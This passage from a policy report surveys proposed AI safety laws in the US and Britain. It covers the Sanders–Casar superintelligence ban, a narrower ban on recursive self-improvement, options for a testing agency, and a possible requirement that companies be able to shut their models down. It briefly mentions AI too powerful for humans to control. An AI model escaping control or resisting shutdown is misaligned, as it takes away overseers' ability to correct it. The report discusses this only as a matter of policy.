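Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, rather than leave the decision to companies or an agency. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's outline, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

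The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes the main objection, which is that the ban would cover existing systems. Models already outperform experts at some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a definition based on exceeding human ability could easily include products people use every day. But a ban that applied only to full superintelligence might come too late, which is presumably why the bill includes precursors.

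In November Casar said a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. This ban would not affect ordinary products, but lawmakers would have to decide how much AI involvement in research is too much. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them, so banning all such help would disrupt companies' daily work. If the ban covered only research that AI does with no human involvement, a company could easily avoid it by having one employee approve each step.

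Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it restricts when a company can use a new model for research, rather than how much of the research AI does. An inspector would still have to distinguish research that makes models stronger from research that makes them safer, and the two often overlap.

### Who would run the tests

Mandatory testing needs an agency with the legal authority to demand models from developers. Amodei suggests CAISI, which would need a statute giving it that authority, a secure budget and a fixed task. Even then, CAISI would not be independent of the White House unless Congress also protected its leadership.

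Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. Such a body could perhaps pay specialists more than the government does. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Support from the companies it would regulate makes the idea easier to carry out, but also raises the worry that the body would go easy on them.

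Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new government agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, and handle competition and data protection. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies would leave many of the industry's problems unaddressed. Creating such an agency would take longer than expanding CAISI.

The Institute for Progress, a research group, wants the government to prepare before it decides whether to slow AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, so they mainly recommend steps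 that would be useful either way, such as giving officials more information about what is happening inside the companies.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that governments should agree on international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

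Burnham's position has some logic, because most leading developers are American and a law that Britain passed alone would be hard to enforce against them. But the summit where he hopes to agree those principles is not until November 2027. If the government waits for it, a British AI law is unlikely to take effect before 2028. Meanwhile, AISI would depend on developers giving it access voluntarily, unless ministers obtain inspection powers through the cybersecurity bill already in Parliament.

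### Prospects in the new Congress

The Democrats' large victories in the November midterm elections have made an American safety law more likely. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would need only four Republican votes. Wiblin, who supports stronger rules, thinks this is probably achievable. Republican senators including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI, and four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development.

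AI companies that ask for rules may not be the best advocates for them. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers were losing patience with the industry's leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

The proposals that could pass soonest are aimed at China. Anthropic and OpenAI support three bills that lawmakers hope to include in a defence bill before the end of 2026. The bills would track Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, but they would not require American developers to test their models.

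President Trump is the main obstacle to binding safety rules, which he opposes mainly because of competition with China. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

Wiblin expects the strongest bills to fail that test for now. He sees better chances for rules on protecting models from theft, and possibly for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and a requirement that companies be able to shut their models down.
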